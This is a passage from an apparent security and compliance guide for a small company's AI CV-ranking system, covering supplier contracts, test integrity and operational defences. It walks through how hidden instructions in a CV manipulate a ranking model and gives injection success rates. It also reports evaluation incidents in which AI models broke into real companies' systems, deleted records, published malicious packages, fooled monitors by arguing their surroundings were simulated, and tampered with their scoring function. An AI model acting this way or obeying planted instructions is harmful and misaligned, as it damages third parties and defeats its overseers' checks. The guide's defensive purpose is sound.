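The company is also an outside software vendor to each employer. ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function (5.1.2-6). The ranking system needs to read applications for open positions and write back a score. If it can also read salary offers, anyone who breaks into the company may be able to read every employer's offers.

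Anthropic disabled the affected software and turned it back on once the vendors confirmed their repairs, 凤凰网 reports. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real measure is independent verification that the attack paths are closed. A small company can do this on a smaller scale by asking the vendor for the retest report, or by having its own tester repeat the attack with the vendor's permission.

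### Written agreements under Article 25

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a provider and its suppliers to have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, the text published by the European Commission also lists AI models among the supplies the article covers.

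The duty in Article 25(4) covers what suppliers give the provider but does not directly limit what they may take. An agreement could comply and still let the labelling contractor keep a million applications indefinitely. Article 25(4) also does not mention audits or the deletion of data. Prompt notice of incidents arguably falls under "information", because the company needs it to report serious incidents to the authorities on time.

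The paragraph covers only what a provider uses or integrates in the high-risk system. Cloud hosting for the ranking system probably qualifies, but the company's payroll software does not. The sort of vendor through which Cathedral entered Anthropic could therefore fall outside Article 25 altogether.

Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. The company therefore needs no agreement with the volunteers behind an open-source library. A small open-source model that only detects the language of a CV is probably exempt too, because the exemption's wording treats AI models as a kind of component, although it does not list them separately. An integrator that installs free software for a fee would probably still need an agreement for its own service.

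The exemption reduces the supplier's paperwork but does not change the company's duties under Article 15. Without an agreement, the company has to rely on its own checks of the files.

### Contract terms

| Subject | What the labelling contractor should agree to | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Named accounts, a second factor for signing in, a dedicated environment | "Reasonable security" is hard to enforce |
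| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, and preserved logs | Confirming a breach can take weeks |
| Audit | Access to logs and test reports, and an inspection after any breach | The contractor's own account may be incomplete |
| Subcontractors | A current list, consent to additions, and the same duties for each | Data can pass to a firm the company has never assessed |
| Use of data | No training of the contractor's own models on the applications | Deleting the files would not remove what a model had learned |
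| End of contract | Return of labelling records, then deletion of all copies, including backups | Old copies can leak years later |

National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) calls the rights to use and train on data the most consequential terms in an AI contract. It recommends banning suppliers from training on a customer's data unless the customer opts in. If the customer opts in, the supplier should keep that data separate from other customers' data and never try to re-identify people in it.

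The Mercor case exposes a gap in the subcontractor clause. LiteLLM was software that Mercor used, so a list of Mercor's subcontractors would probably have omitted it. The company should ask for a separate list of the main software that handles its data.

The contractor should give the company the record of who set each label and when, so that the company can still trace false labels. The company should check that it can read the file before the contractor deletes anything.

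ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud operators support compliance with its infrastructure requirements (5.2.2-6). It also recommends that System Operators obtain assurance that any outside organisation responsible for AI security risks can address them (5.1.3-3). Because both provisions are recommendations, a contract that covers neither subject does not by itself breach the standard.

### Reviewing and ending access

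Partners change after they sign, so the company should review those with access to applications or the model at least once a year, and sooner after a breach, a takeover or a new subcontractor. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) also recommends a way to update the agreement after major changes to a model. Checking the list of accounts is usually the most useful part of a review, because people leave and projects finish without anyone telling the administrator.

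When the work ends, the company disables the partner's accounts, cancels its keys and tokens, closes network connections and collects any equipment. Someone then tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail. This test would have revealed that LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked.

ETSI also requires a Developer or System Operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model to involve the Data Custodians and securely dispose of those assets (5.5.1-1). Because the rule refers to ownership, it may not cover lending a university a copy for six months, but the company should apply it to loans anyway.

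### When the supplier is too large to negotiate with

A company with ten employees cannot dictate terms to a multinational cloud host. It will get the standard contract, which is unlikely to let it inspect a data centre, and refusing to sign will barely affect the host. By contrast, Meta could pause its work with Mercor and expect a response.

Standard terms save a small firm the cost of drafting and show it what a balanced contract looks like. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* comes with standard clauses for cloud contracts, and the AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. A supplier can decline to use these terms, but Article 25(4) gives the small firm a better argument. It addresses the supplier as well as the provider,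 so a supplier that refuses any agreement is failing in its own duty. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also interprets the article as setting responsibilities for third-party suppliers.

Certification suits a large host because one auditor does the work that hundreds of customers would otherwise each have to repeat. But its value depends on the auditor and on what the certificate covers. Tom's Hardware repeats an allegation that LiteLLM relied on fake security credentials from a supplier, Delve. Genuine credentials might not have stopped the March attack, because it came through a compromised security scanner. The company should check who issued a certificate, whether it is still valid and whether it covers the service it is buying.

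Technical limits are the strongest response because they need no negotiation. The company can remove names before it uploads applications, encrypt stored files with keys that the host does not hold, and keep backups with a second host. However, ordinary processors need readable data, so the host may still be able to see applications while the system is ranking them.

The company can realistically change its labelling or login supplier because there are many competitors. Changing cloud host is harder once the system is built around one, so it is best to compare hosts during design. The company already avoids sending CVs to a model supplier because it runs a downloaded model itself.

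The objection is correct about negotiation, but the problem it raises harms security much less than it first appears to. Technical limits cannot supply information, however. Encryption, for example, does not reveal a breach at the company's host. If a large supplier withholds something the company needs to comply with the Act, the company's duties stay the same, and it may have to build the system without that supplier.

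### Evidence of partner controls

| Evidence | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| Register of partners | Every organisation with an account, a copy of data or a connection, including ordinary business software |
| Due diligence file for the labelling contractor | Questions about AI-specific risks, answers dated before signing, and what the company did about weak ones |
| Current permissions | Each partner account belongs to a named person and reaches only what that person's work needs |
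| Logs and alerts for partner accounts | At least one alert that somebody investigated |
| Contracts, including agreements under Article 25 | The terms above, or a note of which ones the supplier refused and what the company did instead |
| File on a finished contract | Returned labelling records, confirmation of deletion, and a failed test of the old credentials |

The assessor can check the register against the company's payment records and login system. A firm that is paid every month or has an active account, but is missing from the register, has probably not been through due diligence either. The assessor can then choose a partner whose contract ended last year and ask an administrator to test whether its old account and keys still work.

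## Protecting tests, test results and the release decision

The test laboratory has more influence over the ranking system than most of the company's partners do, because its results largely decide whether the system goes on sale. Someone who wants a weak system released can try to hide the weakness from the tests or, perhaps more easily, interfere with the tests themselves.

### What to test

CEN-CENELEC lists five kinds of security test in the draft prEN 18282. The table applies them to the ranking system, with examples and definitions of failure that the company would have to decide for itself.

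| Test in the draft | What the laboratory could do | What could count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance | Plant false records in a copy of the training data, run the usual checks, and fine-tune a test model on what remains | The planted certificate raises an applicant's rank |
| Adversarial | Reword CVs or hide instructions in them, without changing the applicant's qualifications | The applicant rises more than five places |
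| Confidentiality | Try to extract past CVs or the system prompt, and guess which applications were in the training set | Any real CV text appears, or the guesses beat chance by an agreed margin |
| Model or algorithm exploitation | Pad CVs with irrelevant text, or ask the tool to do another job, such as drafting an email | Padding improves the rank, or the tool does the other job |
| Composite and red-team | Combine methods, for instance by using a recruiter's view of the scores to refine a hidden instruction | The testers reach a goal that both sides agreed beforehand |

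The poisoning test checks the company's process but provides little evidence about the model on sale, which may already contain a backdoor that nobody at the laboratory knows about.

ETSI recommends checking that a model's outputs do not let System Operators or End-users reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data (provision 5.2.5-4), or give them unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1). These checks do not cover job applicants, so the laboratory should also test what someone can achieve by submitting only a CV.

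For each test, the testers need to state what they assume the attacker knows. An applicant may learn only whether they got an interview, while a recruiter sees scores and an engineer can read the model's parameters. Because the company started from a public model, an outsider can download that model, practise attacks on it and then try the best ones on the real system. The laboratory should assume that some applicants will do this. A report that the system "resisted 98% of attacks" means little unless it also gives the testers' level of access and the number of attempts they made.

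The laboratory should test the version that employers will receive, with its final compression, system prompt and filters. It should then repeat the adversarial tests with the filters off. If a filter removes every hidden instruction before the model reads it, the first tests show only that the filter works, not how the model would respond if an applicant's instruction got past it.

### What a clean result proves

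Suppose that the laboratory tries 300 hidden instructions and none of them works. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives approximately this upper limit, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such trials.

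The trials also have to be independent, but in security tests they often are not. A tester might write 30 instructions and paste each into ten CVs, for 300 trials. If an instruction fails on the first CV, it will probably fail on the other nine. With a correlation of 0.5 between trials that share an instruction, the 300 trials carry about as much information as $300/(1+9\times0.5)\approx55$ independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 5%.

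Even 300 properly independent trials provide no evidence about a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test set. If no test CV mentions the invented certificate, three million more trials of the same kind would not help. Evidence against a backdoor has to come mainly from provenance records and scans of the model, both of which have limits. Recent models can also recognise some tests, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness affects their behaviour.

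Most systems fail some trials, so the acceptance criterion has to allow a number of failures. If it allows 10 in 1,000, a system with exactly 10 failures would pass, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 1.7% at 95% confidence. A company that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% should allow no more than four failures in 1,000. The looser criterion is acceptable if whoever sets it knows that it permits true rates somewhat above 1%.

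### Four altered records

Now suppose the system fails 14 of the 1,000 trials. Under the criterion, the company should refuse to release it. But if someone changes four results from "fail" to "pass", the pass rate rises from 98.6% to 99.0% and the system qualifies for release. A reader of a summary would be unlikely to notice so small a change. Planting a backdoor requires altering more records, and the backdoor has to survive training, whereas this edit takes effect as soon as someone saves the file.

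An honest-looking argument can have the same effect as the edit. A manager could say that the 14 failures were bad luck, and the test result would not rule this out. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, a test of 1,000 trials would produce 14 or more failures about 13% of the time. But the true rate could also be as high as 2.2%. The result alone cannot settle the argument, so the company needs a rule it adopted before anyone knew the result.

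### Leaked tests and unreliable graders

A leaked test set makes a system look safer than it is. An engineer may copy failed test CVs into the training data to fix the failures, without intending to cheat, and the model then learns those particular cases. Suppose the system would fail 2% of new cases, but half of the 1,000 test cases have leaked and no longer cause failures. The expected number of failures drops from 20 to 10, and the chance of meeting the criterion of at most 10 failures rises from about 1% to about 58%.

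The laboratory can look for leakage by writing new test cases and comparing the system's results on the old and new ones. If the system fails 1% of the old cases and 5% of the new ones, it was probably trained on the old ones, though the new ones may just be harder.

Laboratories are also targets for theft. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

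Anyone who can edit the expected answers can hide failures without changing the system. Automated graders add another weakness. Suppose a second language model reads the short reason the ranking model gives for each ranking and judges whether a hidden instruction influenced the ranking. If the ranking model repeats part of the instruction in its reason, that text may manipulate the grader too.

Anthropic had a similar problem in September 2026, when it used records of past incidents to test new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors missed the most worrying incident because the model had written an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and they accepted it. The ranking system can avoid this problem in most of its tests. Ordinary code can compare an applicant's rank with and without the hidden instruction, so no language model has to judge the result.

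Human graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers who dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. The same post reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with the function that scored it. Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree, but a test of any agent should keep the grading software where the agent cannot write to it.

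The volume of material can force testers to rely on automated analysis. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A laboratory that relies on automated analysis should have people regrade a random sample of the results, including passes. An altered record would be among the passes, which staff tend to leave unchecked while they examine failures closely.

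### Test environments connected to real systems

Anthropic's September account covers four incidents, including those it disclosed in July, in which misconfigured test machines gave its Claude models access to real organisations' systems. Each incident happened during an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The same partner built all the exercises.

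| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on the public Python index, which 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

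Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives the timeline for the first three discoveries. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

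The first search, prompted by a known incident elsewhere, missed a set of records that contained the January incident with Opus 4.6. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, and an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had therefore held evidence of real break-ins in its own test logs for months.

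In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to identify a real system. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

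Whichever explanation carries more weight, the company in the example can act on the same point. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and it says that it had largely relied on that single layer of defence. It now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

- run the tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
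- have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision, before the real tests start
- confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for a way round it
- state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment
- monitor the run live, and stop it if the model goes outside the limits.

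The wording of the limits matters because a claim in them can turn out to be false. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in all four incidents, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

The current ranking system cannot browse the web or run code, so it could not repeat these attacks. But if the laboratory connected the planned version that schedules interviews to an employer's real email account during a test, a successful test attack could make it invite hundreds of real people to interviews that do not exist. An intruder could also use an open connection to copy the secret test cases.

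### Selective reporting and pressure on the decision

A company can mislead its own decision-makers by reporting test results selectively, even if it doesn't falsify any records. If the true failure rate is 1.4%, a test of 1,000 new cases would meet the criterion by chance about 17% of the time. If a team runs five such tests and reports only the best, the chance that it can report a pass rises to about 62%. Discarding four failed trials as "malformed CVs" after seeing the results has the same effect as altering their results.

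A release decision can also rest on thin evidence. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. Most of its automated tests were no longer informative because the models scored near the top. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even a unanimous answer from 16 randomly chosen people would be compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the original report, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, too late to inform the release decision.

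Commercial pressure can lead people to accept thin evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The company in the example could face similar pressure in November 2027. If a manager delays the release to fix four failures, the company could lose the AI Act's exemption for systems sold before 2 December.

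Pressure can affect the criteria for release as well as the test results. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under the third level's protections without the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objects more broadly that Anthropic can change the 2026 version at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust.

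A developer sometimes has good reasons to change a criterion, since threats change and early tests can be badly designed. An outsider needs to know whether the change came before or after the result it affected, and who approved it.

### The protections, in order

The company should set its acceptance criteria in a written document before the laboratory receives the model. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds. For each attack, the document should state the attacker's assumed knowledge, the number of trials, what counts as a failure and the maximum number of failures. It should also settle points that people often dispute afterwards, such as which trials are invalid and how many repeat tests the company may run. The company then sends a hash of the document to the laboratory. If someone later raises the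 maximum number of failures from 10 to 15, the document will no longer match the hash. If a criterion proves badly chosen, the company can amend it openly and run the tests again on new cases.

Next, the laboratory writes a test set and keeps it secret. ETSI requires organisations to protect test data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4), but this rule still allows an engineer with permission to read the cases. The company therefore has to withhold permission from everyone who builds the model. Engineers need examples of failures to repair them, so the laboratory can give them half of the failed cases, remove those from future tests and use the other half to check the repair.

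The people who build the system should not evaluate it. In a company with ten employees, the evaluators may be one colleague who did not work on the model and the laboratory. Neither should receive a bonus that depends on the release date, and the company should pay the laboratory a fixed fee regardless of the result.

For every trial, the laboratory's software then records the hash of the model, the hash of the test CV, the output and the grade, and immediately signs the entry with a key that the company does not hold. Changing four entries afterwards would invalidate their signatures. Signing does not help if somebody changes a grade before the software signs it, or if the person changing it holds the key.

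An independent repeat covers some of that gap, but a small sample can easily miss altered records. If someone has altered four of 1,000 records and a second team repeats 100 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes an altered record is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. The team would have to repeat about 530 for a 95% chance. Ranking 1,000 test CVs takes a computer little time, so the second team should repeat all of them whenever the result is close to the limit, and reserve sampling for tests that people have to grade. Both teams need the same settings, since a model that answers differently each time would produce mismatches even if nobody had altered the records.

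The release decision needs a record that names the person who decided and lists what that person read, with the hashes of the model, the criteria and the signed results. The record should include any objection from the testers in their own words. The product team could also summarize 14 failures as "around 1%", so the decision-maker should receive the laboratory's report directly.

Any exception needs written reasons from someone with the authority to grant it. If the company wants to release the system with 14 failures, that person could record that employers will see a warning whenever a CV contains hidden text, that recruiters will read the top ten applications themselves, and that the exception ends after 60 days. A second person from outside the product team should sign the record. Article 15 still applies when the company makes an exception to its own criterion, so the company must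 also explain in the record why the system is still secure enough to sell.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside laboratory adds independence only if it has enough access to find problems and can report them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published terms for evaluators who work inside their offices. These evaluators study much more powerful systems than a small company's and mainly look for misaligned behaviour, but a small company also has to agree with its laboratory on access and reporting.

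Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) set out the conditions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. The most detailed published terms are those for Apollo Research, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and those in Transluce's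 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and safety documents |
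| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exclusions | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; it must confirm what staff said unless Apollo can prove it another way | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
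| Disclosing the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can say how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI declined |

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives the evaluator more than either OpenAI agreement does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics consider the November terms a retreat. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships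 with them.

Anthropic offers the best terms only to METR, so the table is not a ranking of the two companies. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need the company's approval before they publish. METR also works with OpenAI, on a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. Both companies choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that publishes an embarrassing report has reason to worry that it won't get another contract.

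OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has two features worth copying. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report. If OpenAI removes an important finding from the public version, at least one group outside the product team will still have read it.

The first results under Anthropic's terms show that redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check. They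 still have to trust METR's judgement.

Developers also want time to repair a weakness before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this one of its principles for outside assessment. The request is reasonable, since publishing a working attack on the ranking system would help applicants use it. But the delay should apply only to publication, because whoever decides on the release needs the finding the same day.

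The company's contract with its laboratory can adapt these terms. The laboratory should choose its own test cases and be free to give its full report to any employer who signs a confidentiality agreement. The company may remove trade secrets from a public version, but the laboratory should mark every removal and state whether it changes the conclusion. The report should also list any access the company refused. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include financial independence. A laboratory lacks this if one customer provides most of its income, so an employer should also ask where the laboratory's income comes from.

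### Evidence an assessor should see

| Evidence | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | A version older than the first test result, with a matching hash at the laboratory |
| Test plan | Each attack, the attacker's assumed knowledge, the number of independent trials and the failure rate that they could rule out |
| List of every test run | Failed, repeated and abandoned runs, with a reason for each trial that somebody excluded |
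| Access log for the test set | No one who built the model, and a date on which each disclosed case left the set |
| Check of the test environment | A failed attempt to reach an outside website, recorded before each evaluation |
| Signed results | Valid signatures from a key that the company does not hold, and the hash of the model now on sale |
| Independent repeat | Who did it, how many trials it covered and how they explained each difference |
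| Laboratory contract | A fee that does not depend on the result, the right to report limits on access, and marked redactions |
| Release record | A named decision-maker, the evidence that person read, any objections, and reasons and an end date for each exception |

The assessor should personally count the failures in the signed log and compare the total with the one in the release record. If the log contains 14 failures and the release record only 10, the company should be able to produce the four missing trials and a reason for leaving out each one, dated before the release decision.

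## Securing operation, updates and retirement

The release record describes one version of the ranking system at the time of release. After that, people outside the company write the system's input and engineers keep changing the system, so the company has to keep checking it until the last copy is deleted.

### Limits to set before the first application arrives

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its task needs. The planned version that schedules interviews is riskier than the current one, because the easiest way to build it is to give the model access to a recruiter's whole mailbox. In a safer design, the model can propose a time only for applicants whom a recruiter has already chosen, and a separate, ordinary program sends a fixed message to the address on the application form. The company should also start the model afresh for each CV, with no other applicant's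 file in its input, so that an instruction in one CV cannot make the model reveal another applicant's file.

Query limits give an attacker fewer attempts. The company could accept one application per person for each vacancy and send any later version to a recruiter instead of the model. Recruiters can see scores, so the company could also set an alert for when one recruiter account submits 20 nearly identical CVs in a day. Neither measure stops an applicant from practising on the public model that the company started from.

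ETSI requires System Operators to give End-users accessible guidance that covers the system's limitations and potential failures (provision 5.3.1-2.1). System Operators must also explain how they use and store End-users' data, including any use for retraining (5.3.1-1). A recruiter who clicks "good match" should therefore know that the click may help train the next version. One page of guidance is enough if it also covers how to report a suspicious ranking and notes that the model can generate a convincing explanation for a manipulated score.

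### How an instruction in a CV reaches the model

Suppose that an applicant for a job in IT support has half the experience of the other candidates.

1. The applicant adds a line to the CV telling the screening software to rank this candidate first. The line is in white, one-point type.
2. A recruiter who opens the PDF sees an ordinary CV.
3. The ranking system's software extracts the text from the PDF. It ignores colour and size, so the hidden line comes out looking like all the others.
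4. The software pastes this text below the company's own instructions and sends everything to the model as one sequence of tokens.
5. Training has made the model follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence reliably separates the company's from the applicant's. The model may therefore give the CV a top score.
6. The recruiter sees the score and a plausible reason that doesn't mention the hidden line.

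Applicants already hide text in this way. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs and flagged about 1% of them. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from a job advertisement, rather than hidden instructions. The researchers did not measure whether any of this text changed a decision.

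### How often injection works

A single line added to a CV can change how an undefended AI system ranks candidates. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two older models rank ten invented CVs from equally qualified candidates. One CV contained an added line that either praised the candidate or told the model to rank that candidate above the rest. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both kinds of line moved the candidate up about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the instruction. When the candidates' experience varied, the instruction moved less experienced candidates up by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. The trick is therefore most effective when few candidates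 use it, which is still the case.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants could read the conversation before they attacked, which real attackers rarely can. VentureBeat, and The Decoder in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report Anthropic's results for two later models.

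| Test | What the figure measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baxi and colleagues, undefended models | Rounds in which one added line improved the rank | 7% to 93% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | All attempts against each model | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface | Breached by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 on a general injection test | Breached within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
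| The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% on the general test, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two later models, reports a further improvement. These figures are not directly comparable, because some count single attempts and others count targets breached after many attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 25 of them would have succeeded at least once in 99% of cases, but even 200 attempts did so in only 78.6%. Some targets evidently resist almost every attempt while others are breached quickly, so the company cannot calculate its risk from a single-attempt rate.

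None of the tests on the newer models involved ranking CVs. The company downloaded a fairly small model, which may not resist attacks as well as Opus 5, so it needs test results from its own system.

### What separation and restricted actions achieve

One defence is to separate data from instructions. The software puts the CV between special markers, and the system prompt tells the model never to follow anything inside them. The software also removes any copies of the markers from the CV, so that an applicant cannot end the marked section early. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this defence and filtering on 72 CVs containing injected instructions. Filters that removed hidden text, odd characters and known phrases let 16.7% of the attacks through, but no attacks succeeded with the markers alone.

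Barach got zero because the screening model was a simulation programmed to ignore instructions between the markers. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly. Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps, but it is not a complete defence either. Participants in the competition found successful attacks on all 13 models, including Meta's SecAlign, which has such training. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work in which attackers adapted their methods and broke several defences that had no previously reported successful attacks.

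Separating instructions from data does not stop hidden keywords, because the model is supposed to treat a list of skills as data. The company can stop them by extracting only the text a person would see on the page. To get past this check, an applicant has to leave the text visible. Barach points out that a visible instruction to the screening software would give the applicant away, but a visible false claim about experience would not. Recruiters still have to check those claims.

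A detector can also flag hidden text for review. Zhang and colleagues built one that finds tiny or camouflaged type and then asks a language model whether the text seems manipulative. It costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV. In a comparison, two general-purpose injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the hidden text, because they are designed to detect instructions. But about one in seven of the CVs that the new detector flagged were false positives, often caused by a decorative element or a fragment left by conversion software. Flagged CVs should therefore go to a recruiter and never be rejected automatically.

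Restricting a model's actions limits the damage when every other defence fails. A successful injection can at worst produce a wrong ranking if the model can only return a score between 0 and 100, but it can cause a leak if the model can send email. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed even without safeguards. The tasks there also differed from those in other settings, so the restrictions may not explain the whole difference in results.

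### What to log, and how to recognise an attack

ETSI requires System Operators to log system and user actions (5.4.2-1). The company should record the version of each component, including the text extractor, as well as the filter results, the score, the stated reason and what the recruiter did next. For the scheduling version, it should also log every action in another system. NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so the logs need the same protection as the CVs.

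Investigators also need the CV itself to reproduce the ranking, because the hash only lets them confirm which file the system ranked. The company could keep encrypted copies for a fixed period that complies with data-protection law, and keep the hashes for longer.

The mix of applicants changes over time, which engineers call data drift. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes usually indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong. If a large retailer closes, thousands of its staff may apply in the same week, which could be mistaken for an attack. A patient attacker can also avoid abrupt changes by adding only a few false examples a month.

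A fixed set of reference CVs makes changes in the system easier to detect. The company runs the same 500 invented CVs through the live system every night and never uses them for training. Since the CVs stay the same, a change in their scores means that something in the system has changed.

| What staff notice | Scores of the reference CVs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants from one industry, and different average scores | Unchanged | The population has changed | Check whether the model is still accurate for these applicants |
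| Rankings shift overnight | Changed | Someone changed the model, prompt or software | Compare hashes and the change log |
| One phrase keeps appearing near the top | Unchanged | A backdoor, an injection or a genuine qualification | Remove the phrase and rank the same CVs again |
| One account submits many similar CVs | Unchanged | Someone is probing the system | Suspend the account and read its queries |

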